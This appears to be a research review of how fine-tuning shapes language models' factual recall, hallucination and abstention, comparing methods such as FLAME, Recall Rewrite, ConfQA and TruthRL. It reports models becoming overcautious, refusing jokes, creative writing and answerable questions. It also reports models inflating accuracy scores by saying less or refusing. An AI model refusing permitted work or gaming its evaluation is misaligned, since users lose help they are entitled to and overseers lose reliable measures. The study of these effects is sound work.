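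A different experiment, by Dang and colleagues, suggests that the model doesn't merely lack practice in recalling the affected kind of fact. They trained the model on the questions and answers as further pre-training text and prompted it with solved examples at test time. With unfamiliar birth-year questions, accuracy on known birth years was 56.0 percent after the original, short run and 13.0 percent after training on ten times as much data. With familiar questions, the same increase in data raised accuracy from 65.5 to 81.7 percent. Lack of practice might stop accuracy from rising, but it wouldn't make it fall this far.

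### Attention or stored associations?

A model could fail to recall a fact because it no longer attends enough to the name in the question, or because the memory that the name leads to has changed. Dang and colleagues favour the first explanation. They found that, just before answering, a model trained on unfamiliar facts attended less to the person's name in its middle and later layers than a model trained on familiar facts did. As the number of unfamiliar facts rose, both attention to the name and accuracy fell.

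To test whether attention plays a causal role, they penalised changes in the attention layers' output during training. This considerably reduced the damage to the affected kind of fact. But the penalty also made a model trained only on familiar facts about 4 percent less accurate and reduced its attention to names by 9 percent.

*How do language models learn facts?* reports that attention hardly changed while the model's knowledge collapsed. The damage also occurred in the toy network, which has no attention layers. The researchers conclude that training mainly corrupts associations in the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each token's state separately. Kaplan and colleagues similarly found that updating only the feed-forward layers of their model did as much damage as updating the whole model.

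The two findings about attention may be compatible, because the studies used different baselines. Dang and colleagues compared two fine-tuned models, and the downside of their penalty suggests that training on familiar facts increases attention to names. Much of the apparent fall in attention could therefore be the absence of this increase. Their model also had to learn to answer questions after training on biographies, while the other study's model continued training on biographies and had no new format to learn. Attention may matter most when a model is learning a new way to use its facts, and stored associations may matter most when it is learning new facts.

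### New answers that turn up in the wrong place

Interference should also affect which wrong answers the model gives. If learning about Bergadena pulls Milan towards Greece, the model should start to answer "Greece" to other questions where that is wrong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, observed this effect and called it priming.

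In one study, researchers had a language model write 1,320 short texts, ranging from true statements to scrambled words, each built around one of 12 keywords for a colour, place, job or food. While training a PaLM-2, Gemma or Llama model, they included one of these texts in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples. One text stated that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, a model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

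They measure the leak for a keyword w as the average factor by which its probability grows across unrelated contexts c on the same theme:

$$S_{\text{prime}}=\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(w\mid c)}{P_{\text{before}}(w\mid c)}\right]$$

This score measures how much a word's probability rises, not how many facts the model loses. A word that goes from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100, even though the model's usual answer stays the same. But the pattern of increases fits interference. The probability of "vermilion" rose much more on other questions about colours than on questions about countries or jobs. A general habit of guessing wouldn't explain why the model favours that particular word.

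The best predictor of a leak was the keyword's probability in its text before training. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand leaked, and more predictable ones hardly did. This relationship appeared after only three presentations of a text, 20 batches apart. Sun and colleagues tested whether low probability caused the leaks by rewriting 48 of the texts with the worst leaks so that intermediate phrases led up to the keyword. The leak shrank by a median of 75 percent in PaLM-2 and 50 percent in Gemma and Llama, and the models still memorised the original texts.

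The single-step update doesn't explain the threshold. The size of the first push towards a keyword depends mainly on one minus its probability, which is nearly the same for a probability of one in a hundred (0.99) as for one in ten thousand (0.9999). A rarer keyword needs a larger total change before the model memorises it, and the leak could grow with that change. The researchers found this relationship in PaLM-2 but not in Gemma or Llama, and they write that the mechanism "still eludes us".

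Another of their results suggests that learning a text and leaking it depend partly on different weight changes. When they discarded the largest 8 percent of the weight changes, PaLM-2 still memorised the texts, but the leak fell by a median of 96 percent.

### Could there still be a habit of guessing?

Gekhman and colleagues took the spread of damage to kinds of question absent from their training data as evidence that the model had learned a habit. Interference could also explain the spread, because the unseen questions were also about people, places and works with names like those in training. In the associative-memory model, such overlap is enough to spread the damage, though Dang and colleagues' results suggest that the damage should weaken as the questions differ more from those in training.

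Kaplan and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle the matter, because it measured the effect of name overlap only on questions about which country a place is in. A better test would be to fine-tune a model on random identifiers and then ask it who founded real companies. If accuracy fell as much as it does after training on real names, a general habit would be the likelier cause. The losses of 0 to 4 points already seen with identifiers are consistent with a small effect of this kind, and the losses Gekhman and colleagues saw on unseen kinds of question were also small, at most 6 points.

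A habit of guessing could also be selective. A model can easily distinguish Loc_fcfb46ee from a city name, so it might learn to guess about identifiers and still rely on its knowledge of cities. Bergadena is harder to distinguish from a real city, so the guessing would extend to Milan. Loss would then rise with similarity, as it does under interference. The two explanations predict different wrong answers. Under interference, the model should tend to place Milan in the country taught for the invented names most like it, whereas a guessing model should fall back on countries that are common answers. The spread of vermilion is closer to what interference predicts, but it comes from a different task.

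The main limitation of the evidence against a habit is that it concerns only lost facts. Kaplan and colleagues did not measure how often their models invented answers to questions the base model couldn't answer. A model trained on a million identifiers could keep nearly all its knowledge of real cities and still become more likely to name a country for a village that wasn't in its training data. One could test this by taking a model that sometimes answers "I don't know", training it on the identifiers, and counting how often it still gives that answer about obscure real places.

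## Does removing unknown facts from ordinary instruction data reduce false claims?

Each training example in a set of quiz questions holds one fact, so a developer can keep or delete the whole example. Ordinary instruction data is harder to sort because one response often mixes known and unknown claims. *Stick to What You Know* used about 3,500 opening exchanges from OASST1, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. The average response contained 18.5 claims. About 38 percent of all claims needed no stored knowledge, and 21 percent of the rest failed the claim-level recall test for Qwen3 4B. About two thirds of the responses contained at least one of these unknown claims. Deleting those responses would remove most of the data, so researchers try to remove or replace single claims instead.

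The study calls this approach knowledge-aligned SFT. Let C(R\*|P) be the set of claims that a model must supply from its weights to write the target response R\* to the prompt P, and let K be the set of facts the base model knows. A training example is knowledge-aligned if

$$C(R^{*}\mid P)\subseteq K(M_{\text{base}})$$

The methods below differ mainly in how they estimate K.

### FActScore

Long answers also need a different measure of accuracy. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed true and false information, so even a single sentence is too large a unit to mark right or wrong. Their measure splits a response y into a set A<sub>y</sub> of short statements, each with one piece of information, and checks each against a chosen source, such as Wikipedia. The score of a response is the fraction of statements that the source supports:

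$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[\text{the source supports } a]$$

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. When human annotators scored biographies this way, ChatGPT got 58.3 percent. Its score fell from 80 percent for the best-known people to 16 percent for the most obscure. Statements near the end of a biography were wrong more often than those near the beginning.

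FActScore measures only precision, so a model can improve its score by saying less. Min and colleagues left refusals out of the average, but *Stick to What You Know* counts each refusal as a perfect response. That rule would have raised ChatGPT's score from 58.3 to about 64, because it declined 14 percent of the requests.

The score also doesn't separate facts the model lost during fine-tuning from answers it invented. None of the studies below checked whether the base model knew the facts that the fine-tuned model got wrong.

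### Training a model on its own answers

One way to keep unknown facts out of the training data is to have the base model write the data. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, first tried this on biographies alone. Llama 2 7B's biographies had a FActScore of 39.1 when it wrote them without documents and 55.4 when it could consult retrieved documents. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on biographies written without documents scored 37.9, and the copy trained on the more accurate ones scored 35.7.

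The gap was much wider with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on preferences. The score fell to 23.5 when the preferred biographies came from the model with documents and the rejected ones from the model without them. It rose to 41.6 when both came from the model without documents and the researchers preferred the more accurate one.

For general instruction data, FLAME has a model classify each prompt by whether the answer needs facts. For prompts that need them, the base model writes ten new responses, guided by the five most similar prompts and their human answers, and these replace the original response. Prompts that don't need facts, such as a request for a story, keep their human response.

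With Llama 2 70B, this raised the biography score from 44.7 under standard SFT to 49.5. The average biography had about one fewer correct fact and seven fewer wrong ones. The base model had scored 53.1 when shown five example biographies, so FLAME undid only part of the harm from SFT. There was no gain on one of the two other sets of factual prompts. FLAME also has a DPO stage with a separate reward for accuracy, which brought further gains on those two sets but not on biographies.

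### Removing claims one at a time

FLAME trains on the base model's own answers, so it reinforces the false claims in them. The other methods judge each claim separately.

*Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) introduces UNIT-cut, which splits the human response into claims, computes the probability the model assigns to each one in context, and removes those below a threshold. This takes little compute, but the probability also depends on a claim's wording and position in the text.

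*Stick to What You Know* adds two methods. Evidence Rewrite, like FLAME, starts from a response written by the base model. The model then expands this response, and a second model splits the result into claims, checks each against Wikipedia, and writes a new response from those that pass. Recall Rewrite starts from the human response and removes the claims that fail the recall test, whether or not they are true. In both methods, the rewriting model may write a refusal instead if too little is left to answer the prompt.

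Recall Rewrite's edits range from changing a phrase to replacing a whole response. One human response calculated how much wood a woodchuck would chuck from the claim that groundhogs eat up to a pound of vegetation a day. The base model contradicted that figure in all ten of its answers, so the rewritten response says "a modest amount of wood" instead. Another response correctly traced a lyric to the Beatles' "Dear Prudence". The base model attributed it to U2 every time, so Recall Rewrite replaced the whole response with a refusal.

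For Qwen3 4B, 87 percent of all claims remained, and 302 of the 3,467 responses became refusals. The processing cost only about $44, but the dataset was small.

### Biographies of 500 people

The researchers fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3 4B on each version of the data for five epochs and asked each copy for biographies of the same 500 people. In the table, a true claim is one that Wikipedia supports. The numbers of false claims and the averages in the last column are calculated from the study's published figures.

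| Training method | Refusals | True claims | False claims | FActScore | Average without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 34.1 | 33.6 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 33.4 | 32.6 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 43.1 | 42.8 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 76.4 | 52.4 |

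Recall Rewrite's score of 76.4 is misleading, because the model declined just over half of the requests and got 100 for each refusal. The average for the 248 biographies it did write is

$$\frac{500\times 76.4-252\times 100}{248}\approx 52.4$$

This is still well above the 33.6 for standard SFT, but the two averages cover different people, because Recall Rewrite's model tends to decline the obscure ones, who are the hardest to describe correctly. On the 248 people that both models described, standard SFT produced 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, and Recall Rewrite produced 10.3 true and 8.0 false. For these people, the share of true claims rose from about 49 to 56 percent. Across all the biographies each model wrote, it rose from 36 to 56 percent, so more than half of that improvement came from the change in which people the model described.

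UNIT-cut gives clearer evidence that removing uncertain claims helps. Its model made about a third fewer false claims than the standard one, while making almost the same number of true claims and refusing no more often.

FLAME did not improve on standard SFT. This may be partly because the model has 4 billion parameters, so its own answers probably contain more errors than those of the 70-billion-parameter model that Lin and colleagues used. Checking the answers helped Evidence Rewrite score higher, but its model also made far fewer true claims.

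The gains were smaller on WildHalu, a set of 500 people, products, places and other subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. Standard SFT and FLAME both scored 74.4, Evidence Rewrite 78.3, UNIT-cut 79.4 and Recall Rewrite 84.1. Recall Rewrite's model refused only 55 times here, and excluding those refusals lowers its score to about 82.

With OLMo 3 7B, the researchers compared only standard SFT and Recall Rewrite. The biography score was 35.2 with standard SFT and 56.6 with Recall Rewrite, but refusals rose from 3 to 120 and true claims fell from 5,347 to 3,730. Excluding refusals, the average scores were about 35 and 43. OLMo's developers also released a version of their own assistant from each stage of post-training. That assistant's biography score rose from 34.7 after SFT to 72.4 after preference optimisation and RL, while refusals rose from 9 to 229. Ordinary post-training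 can evidently raise both the score and the number of refusals without any filtering of claims.

### Which questions does the model decline?

Nearly all of Recall Rewrite's refusals to write biographies were useful, because standard SFT made things up when given the same requests. Standard SFT answered 248 of the 252 requests that Recall Rewrite declined, and in 224 of those biographies fewer than 40 percent of the claims were true. Asked about Maja Jager, a Danish archer, the standard model described a Swedish singer who had won a television contest, and 21 of its 22 claims were false. Only one of the 248 biographies, that of the Brazilian president Lula da Silva, was mostly correct.

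Needless refusals were more common on WildHalu. In 8 of the 55 cases, at least 70 percent of the standard model's claims were true. One of these was about Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots, and all 21 of the standard model's claims were correct.

The model also learned to decline requests that need no facts. It refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. This is probably because the rewriting model had replaced responses to prompts such as "Tell me a funny joke!" with refusals in the training data. The rewriting model had also refused to say whether someone who has eaten no food today has eaten any pizza, although the recall test had removed none of the claims in the original response. Apart from its 30 refusals, the model trained on this data followed instructions as well as the standard model.

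The number of refusals in the training data strongly affects FActScore. When Recall Rewrite's filter was kept but the refusal examples were cut from 302 to 100, the model declined only 66 biography requests and its FActScore fell from 76.4 to 49.7. Of the claims it made, 43.9 percent were true, slightly below UNIT-cut's 45.1 percent. Much of Recall Rewrite's advantage on biographies therefore comes from training the model to abstain, which a developer could also do without rewriting any other response.

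### Changing only the share of known claims

To isolate the effect of unknown claims, the researchers made three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They kept every claim that doesn't need stored knowledge and varied the share of known claims among the rest. The table shows the results on biographies. The last column is again calculated from the published scores.

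| Known claims | Claims per training response | Refusals | True claims | FActScore | Average without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 69.9 | 47.4 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 38.7 | 37.1 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 38.4 | 37.9 |

The model trained only on known claims was clearly the most accurate, even without counting refusals. But the model trained on none of the known claims and the one trained on half were almost equally accurate, whereas the first should have been clearly less accurate if each unknown claim did similar harm. The two were also within a point of each other on WildHalu.

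Differences in training response length make this harder to interpret. Models trained on shorter responses tend to write shorter answers, which are usually more accurate. The 0 percent set has the fewest claims per response, so the shorter answers from models trained on it may hide some of the harm from its unknown claims.

The share of unknown claims can't be the only influence, because both of these models scored higher than standard SFT, which scored 34.1. Standard SFT used the original responses, in which about 79 percent of the claims that need knowledge were known. Those responses were also longer and hadn't been through the rewriting process that added the refusals.

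All three models saw the same number of refusals, yet one declined 214 requests and the others 13 and 4. A plausible explanation is that a model learns from refusals to abstain when it lacks knowledge, but only if the answered examples stay within what it knows. If half the claims in those answers are unknown, the model can't use its lack of knowledge to tell which prompts to refuse. The study has no setting between 50 and 100 percent known claims, so we can't tell from it how many unknown claims it takes to cause this.

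These gains are also unlikely to come mainly from preventing the models from forgetting known facts. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, the model forgot known facts mostly late in training, as it memorised unknown ones. The models here were trained for only five epochs, and the largest change was in how often they answered.

### True data or the model's own?

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) separates who writes the training text from how a developer filters it, two choices that FLAME and Recall Rewrite combine. The researchers took three assistant models of about 7 billion parameters and trained them further to write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms.

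The training text came either from Wikipedia or from the model itself. An external filter checked the model's text against the reference article and kept the claims the article supported. An internal filter kept the claims that a probe of the model's internal states predicted to be true. Every version of a training response had the same number of claims, so no method could score better just by producing shorter text.

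This table shows the share of correct claims in biographies by one of the models, Mistral 7B.

| Training text | Filter | Correct claims (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 29.6 | 1.2 |
| Wikipedia | None needed | 54.9 | 26.9 |
| Wikipedia | Internal | 66.9 | 32.2 |
| Model's own | Random | 53.4 | 28.5 |
| Model's own | External | 69.5 | 27.6 |
| Model's own | Internal | 76.6 | 29.3 |

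The random filter, which keeps claims without regard to accuracy, raised the score by 24 points. That part of the gain has nothing to do with removing false or unfamiliar claims. With this filter, the number of claims per biography fell from 63 to about 12 and refusals became common.

Applying the internal filter to Wikipedia text tests the principle most directly. The researchers treat every claim in that text as true, so the filter can help only by removing true claims that the model doesn't seem to represent as true. It raised accuracy by 12 points here, and by 6 to 30 points across the models and subjects, except for Llama 2 on biographies, where the probe rejected every claim and left nothing to train on.

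The benefit of using the model's own text depends on filtering it. With the external filter, the model's own text beat Wikipedia text for all three models on all three subjects. With the random filter, it did so in only six of the nine cases. This may help explain why FLAME, which has no filter at this stage, worked for Lin and colleagues but not on Qwen3 4B.

The internal filter usually did slightly better than the external one, although it let more false claims into the training data. The researchers take this as evidence that whether the model believes a claim matters more than whether it is true. But the claims that only the internal filter kept were shorter and less detailed. Training on vaguer claims may teach a model to write vaguer ones, which are easier to get right, and controlling the number of claims doesn't prevent that.

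The approach also can't help with a subject the model knows nothing about, except by teaching it to abstain.

### Does factuality training change what a model knows?

*PRISM* (2026) distinguishes filtering the data from methods that instead change the training objective, for example by replacing the single correct next token with a softer target. The penalty that Kaplan and colleagues used to limit drift also changes the objective.

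Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, changed the objective of DPO. Ordinary DPO raises the probability of everything in the preferred response, including its false sentences, and lowers that of everything in the rejected one, including its true sentences. Mask-DPO ignores both. For a preferred response y<sub>w</sub> and a rejected response y<sub>l</sub>, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{true}(y_w)}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}\;-\;\beta\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{false}(y_l)}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}\right)$$

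Here π<sub>θ</sub>(s) is the probability the model now assigns to a sentence s given the prompt and the preceding sentences, and π<sub>ref</sub>(s) is the probability it assigned before training. σ is the logistic function, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point.

The researchers sampled both responses in each training pair from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct itself and used an automatic annotator to find the false sentences. On questions about new topics, the share of sentences the annotator judged correct rose from 49.2 to 77.5 percent, compared with 68.4 percent for ordinary DPO. However, the same annotator had chosen the training pairs, and the score on the independent FActScore rose only from 19.4 to 25.6 percent. When the preferred responses came from a model that could read a reference document, the share the annotator judged correct fell to 39.4 percent,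 below the original model's 49.2. This drop agrees with the FLAME pilot study.

Biographies again contained fewer claims, and a larger share of them were correct. On average, correct claims fell from 16.8 to 12.2 and wrong claims from 31.6 to 15.2.

Gu and colleagues nevertheless argue that the training changes the model's internal knowledge, not just which answers it tends to give. They sampled up to 256 responses per question from each model and scored only the best one. They reason that if training only made good responses more frequent, the untrained model should catch up given enough tries, as earlier research had found in maths. With 256 responses per question, the untrained model reached 81.0 percent and the trained one 94.1 percent.

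The gap narrowed from 22.9 points with one try to 13.1 with 256. We would also expect a lasting gap if training changed only the probabilities, because a long response is correct only if every sentence is. Suppose an answer has ten sentences, each with an independent 50 percent chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is about 1 in 1,000, so 256 tries will produce such an answer only about 22 percent of the time. If training raises the chance for each sentence to 75 percent, which it could do without teaching the model any new facts, the chance that all ten are true rises to about 1 in 18, and 256 tries will almost certainly produce a correct answer.

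The trained model may also score higher because its sentences are vaguer. To show that training changed the model's knowledge, a study would have to find specific facts that the trained model can produce but the untrained model cannot, even when asked many times for short answers. The untrained model might still have stored those facts without being able to recall them.

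## How does a model learn to guess or to say that it does not know?

Fine-tuning shapes what a model does when it lacks the answer to a question. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that a fine-tuned model answers an unfamiliar question with the response that best fitted the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. The model makes up a specific answer if those examples had specific answers, and responds "I don't know" if that was the answer they gave.

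Their reasoning is that the base model already links a familiar question to its answer, and training can build on that link. An unfamiliar question has no such link. Training can still reduce the loss on all the unfamiliar examples at once by finding a single pattern of responses that fits them tolerably well. They call this pattern a "blind guess":

$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{(x_i,s_i)\in D_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

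D<sub>unf</sub> is the set of unfamiliar training examples, x<sub>i</sub> is a question, and L is the loss. s<sub>i</sub> is the target response in SFT and the reward function in RL. P is the same for every question, so the guess does not depend on the question. This is an idealisation, because a model asked for an obscure person's birthplace will still name a place.

In SFT, the best blind guess reproduces the mix of target responses among the unfamiliar examples. The researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one training set, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the right answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C, while the answers to familiar questions were still evenly spread. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions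 moved towards an even spread and the second's towards half B and half C, whatever the right letter was.

The researchers also fine-tuned three copies of the model on trivia questions. To measure how familiar a question was, they sampled 12 answers from the base model and counted the wrong ones. They trained one copy to give the correct answer to every question, and another to give the correct answer to familiar questions and "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones. They trained the third copy, a control, with as many "I don't know" targets as the second, but assigned them without regard to familiarity.

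On unfamiliar test questions, the copy trained only on correct answers gave more and more wrong answers, while the copy trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions increasingly declined. The control copy was equally likely to decline familiar and unfamiliar questions. This is close to the test needed for the imitation argument. It shows that which questions are paired with refusals in the training data matters more than how many refusals there are, since a model learns to abstain selectively only if the refusals are on questions it can't answer.

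The biography models were trained on equal numbers of refusals, but they rarely declined to answer when their answered training examples contained many claims they didn't know. The same rule would explain this, because those examples had made a confident answer the best blind guess.

### When does guessing pay?

In RL, the best blind guess is the response with the highest average reward. Suppose a model has a chance p of answering a question correctly, and the rewards are r<sub>c</sub> for a correct answer, r<sub>w</sub> for a wrong one and r<sub>a</sub> for abstaining. Answering pays if

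$$p\,r_c+(1-p)\,r_w>r_a\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{r_a-r_w}{r_c-r_w}$$

Kang and colleagues tried two sets of rewards. The first gave +2 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the model should answer only if it is more than 60 percent sure. The second also gave −3 for abstaining, which makes even a wild guess better than abstaining. For example, picking one of four options at random earns an average of −1.75, which is worse than abstaining under the first set but better under the second. A benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know" creates the same incentive to guess as the second set.

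The trained models behaved as expected from the arithmetic. On unfamiliar questions, the model that lost 3 points for abstaining guessed at random, and the one that lost nothing abstained. The result supports Goldberg's case for RL, but only when abstaining earns a higher reward than a wrong answer. It doesn't show that the model switches from answering to abstaining at 60 percent.

### Reward models guess too

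For long responses, checking every fact during RL is slow and expensive, so developers often use a reward model to predict the score. But a reward model is also a fine-tuned language model, and Kang and colleagues found that it makes blind guesses too. If all the unfamiliar responses in its training data were correct, it rated even false unfamiliar responses as correct. If they were all incorrect, it rated even true unfamiliar responses as incorrect.

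Overrating does more harm, because it rewards the model for inventing facts. Overrating is likely when the reward model learns from a stronger model's responses, which contain true statements that the reward model cannot verify. To prevent this, the researchers have the reward model's own base model write the training responses. The same topics are then unfamiliar to both models, so most responses on those topics contain errors and get low scores. They call the result a conservative reward model.

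They compared the two kinds on biographies and on plot summaries of books and films, with a reward of 2 points for each correct fact and −3 for each wrong one. Including a fact therefore raises the expected reward only if the fact is more than 60 percent likely to be true. The table shows the percentage of facts that were true.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
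| SFT | 47 | 45 |
| RL, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's responses | 53 | 54 |
| RL, conservative reward model | 64 | 80 |

The RL model trained with the conservative reward model stated at least as many true facts as the SFT model and many fewer false ones, so it didn't improve just by saying less. But it became vaguer on obscure subjects. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the SFT model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The RL model correctly said that the show featured puppets but wrongly called it a series of short films.

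### What "I don't know" costs

Gekhman and colleagues tried the simplest remedy on the training set in which half the facts were Unknown under SliCK. They replaced the answer to every Unknown question with "I don't know" and left the Known answers unchanged. With early stopping, accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0 to 61.8 percent, but the model answered only 58.7 percent of the questions. The table converts these figures into percentages of all test questions.

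| Targets for Unknown questions | Training length | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Early stopping | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| Correct answers | 50 epochs | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

With early stopping, relabelling reduced wrong answers by 34.6 percentage points and correct answers by 6.7. If the model's other answers stayed the same, about one in six refusals replaced a correct answer. Relabelling is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good. This is true in most uses, though perhaps not when a user only wants ideas to check.

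Relabelling also prevented the drop in accuracy that came with long training. Accuracy on answered questions was 61.8 percent at both points, whereas the model trained on the correct answers got worse. This fits the finding that memorising unknown answers causes the late decline, since the relabelled set contains none.

### How Meta chose Llama 3's refusals

An assistant has to handle far more than 12 kinds of question, and there is no answer key for most of what people ask. Meta's researchers therefore used Llama 3's own pre-training text as the answer key. Suppose that text includes the invented sentence "The Tarrow Bridge, designed by Helen Marsh, opened in 1887." The procedure has six steps:

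1. Take the passage containing this sentence from the pre-training data.
2. Prompt Llama 3 to write a factual question about it, such as "Who designed the Tarrow Bridge?"
3. Sample several answers from Llama 3 without showing it the passage. It might name Thomas Telford, John Fowler and Joseph Locke.
4. Have Llama 3 compare each answer with the passage and judge whether it is correct. All three are wrong.
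5. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is informative. All three are, because each gives a specific name. "A well-known engineer" would not be.
6. Because the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal, which becomes the training response.

If Llama 3 had usually named Helen Marsh, it should have learned to answer the question instead of refusing. The informativeness check separates invented answers from vague ones, which need a different correction. Meta also added a small amount of labelled data on sensitive topics where false statements are common, because the pre-training text is sometimes wrong.

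Every question in this procedure concerns something that appeared in Llama 3's training data at least once, so a refusal marks a fact the model failed to retain or can't recall. Meta doesn't report how many samples it used, what threshold counts as "consistently", or how much this step alone reduced hallucination.

### R-Tuning and Meta's 2025 study

R-Tuning, by Zhang and colleagues, is an early method of this kind, and later studies often use it for comparison. It checks the model's answer to each training question, then trains the model to add "I am sure" if the answer was correct and "I am unsure" if it wasn't. When people use the model, the system removes answers marked as unsure. Some later studies use a simpler version that replaces the answer with "I don't know" if the model never gets the question right.

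In *ConfQA*, a study from Meta, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model knows what it knows and can learn to act on that. Models' stated confidence usually rose with their accuracy but was much too high. On CRAG, a set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 70B was right only 33 percent of the time when it stated 80 percent confidence. How often it repeated an answer over 20 tries predicted accuracy better, but asking every question 20 times is too slow for ordinary use.

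They therefore fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 questions about simple facts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. The target was the correct answer if the model had answered the question correctly, and "I am unsure about the answer" if it had not. The training prompts included the instruction "Answer only if you are confident", which users of the finished model can add or leave out.

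The table compares the models on new DBpedia questions and on three sets that weren't used in training: IMDb questions about films, SimpleQA questions about obscure details, and CRAG. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage of wrong ones. The models declined to answer nearly all the remaining questions. The R-Tuning model also learned from DBpedia questions.

| Test questions | Before training | ConfQA, no instruction | ConfQA, with instruction | R-Tuning |
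|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 52.0 / 26.0 | 49.9 / 17.5 | 31.5 / 5.2 | 24.5 / 7.7 |
| IMDb | 44.8 / 21.0 | 43.0 / 16.0 | 32.5 / 4.2 | 25.3 / 4.5 |
| SimpleQA | 20.0 / 35.9 | 17.3 / 26.8 | 4.9 / 2.1 | 3.7 / 13.0 |
| CRAG | 58.7 / 25.7 | 57.0 / 23.4 | 39.4 / 4.4 | 31.6 / 13.4 |

The habit of declining transfers to new subjects. With the instruction, the rate of wrong answers fell to about 5 percent or less on all four sets, but the model also lost 39 percent of its correct answers on DBpedia, 27 percent on IMDb, 33 percent on CRAG and 75 percent on SimpleQA. On DBpedia, it lost about one correct answer for each wrong one it avoided. Without the instruction, it avoided fewer wrong answers but lost only about one correct answer for every four wrong ones it avoided.

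The choice of training questions strongly affects how often a model declines to answer. When Huang and colleagues replaced the DBpedia training questions with MMLU exam questions, the model declined 90 percent of the DBpedia test questions and 93 percent of the CRAG questions. They suspect that MMLU's mix of skills lowered the model's confidence in general. Training the model to answer only questions it had got right on at least four of five tries was also too strict, and that model declined 99 percent of the SimpleQA questions.

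In another version, the target for every training question was the correct answer, even if the model had got the question wrong. On SimpleQA with the instruction, wrong answers rose from 35.2 to 68.4 percent, while correct ones rose only from 16.8 to 17.8 percent. The model declined nearly half of these questions before training and only 14 percent afterwards, which is some of the clearest evidence that SFT can make a model invent more answers. The study has no control trained on known facts alone, so it doesn't show whether the unknown facts or the lack of refusals in the training data caused the change.

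A needless refusal also does less harm if the system can look up the answer. The researchers connected the model to a search system that takes over when the model is unsure. On SimpleQA, this combination answered 77.2 percent of questions correctly, compared with 78.1 percent when the system searched every time. On CRAG, it was slightly more accurate than searching every time, and the median response time fell from 1.9 to 1.3 seconds.

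### Three-way rewards

SFT needs a list of questions the model can't answer, and the list goes out of date as training changes the model. RL can avoid this by scoring the model's current responses throughout training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering earns more than abstaining on average only when the model's chance of being right is above 50 percent.

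They used an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each question and scores each response against the group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the reward for response i, G is the size of the group, and training makes responses with a positive Â more probable. If a group contains only wrong answers and refusals, the refusals score above average and become more common. Enough correct answers in the group raise the average above the reward for refusals, so refusals become rarer. With a two-way reward that gives −1 to both refusals and wrong answers, a refusal never scores higher than a wrong answer, and the researchers found that refusals soon disappeared.

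They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. The table shows Llama's average results without access to documents, as percentages of all questions.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 |
| R-Tuning, simpler version | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
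| RL, two-way reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
| RL, three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

The three-way reward cut wrong answers by 32.6 points and correct answers by only 1.1 points. R-Tuning and ConfQA lost far more correct answers for each wrong answer they avoided, although ConfQA used a larger model and different questions. The 1.1-point net loss may understate the needless refusals, because RL can improve answers to other questions at the same time. The model trained with the two-way reward got 5.7 points more right than the one trained with the three-way reward, so the three-way model refused some questions that a model of its size can learn to answer.

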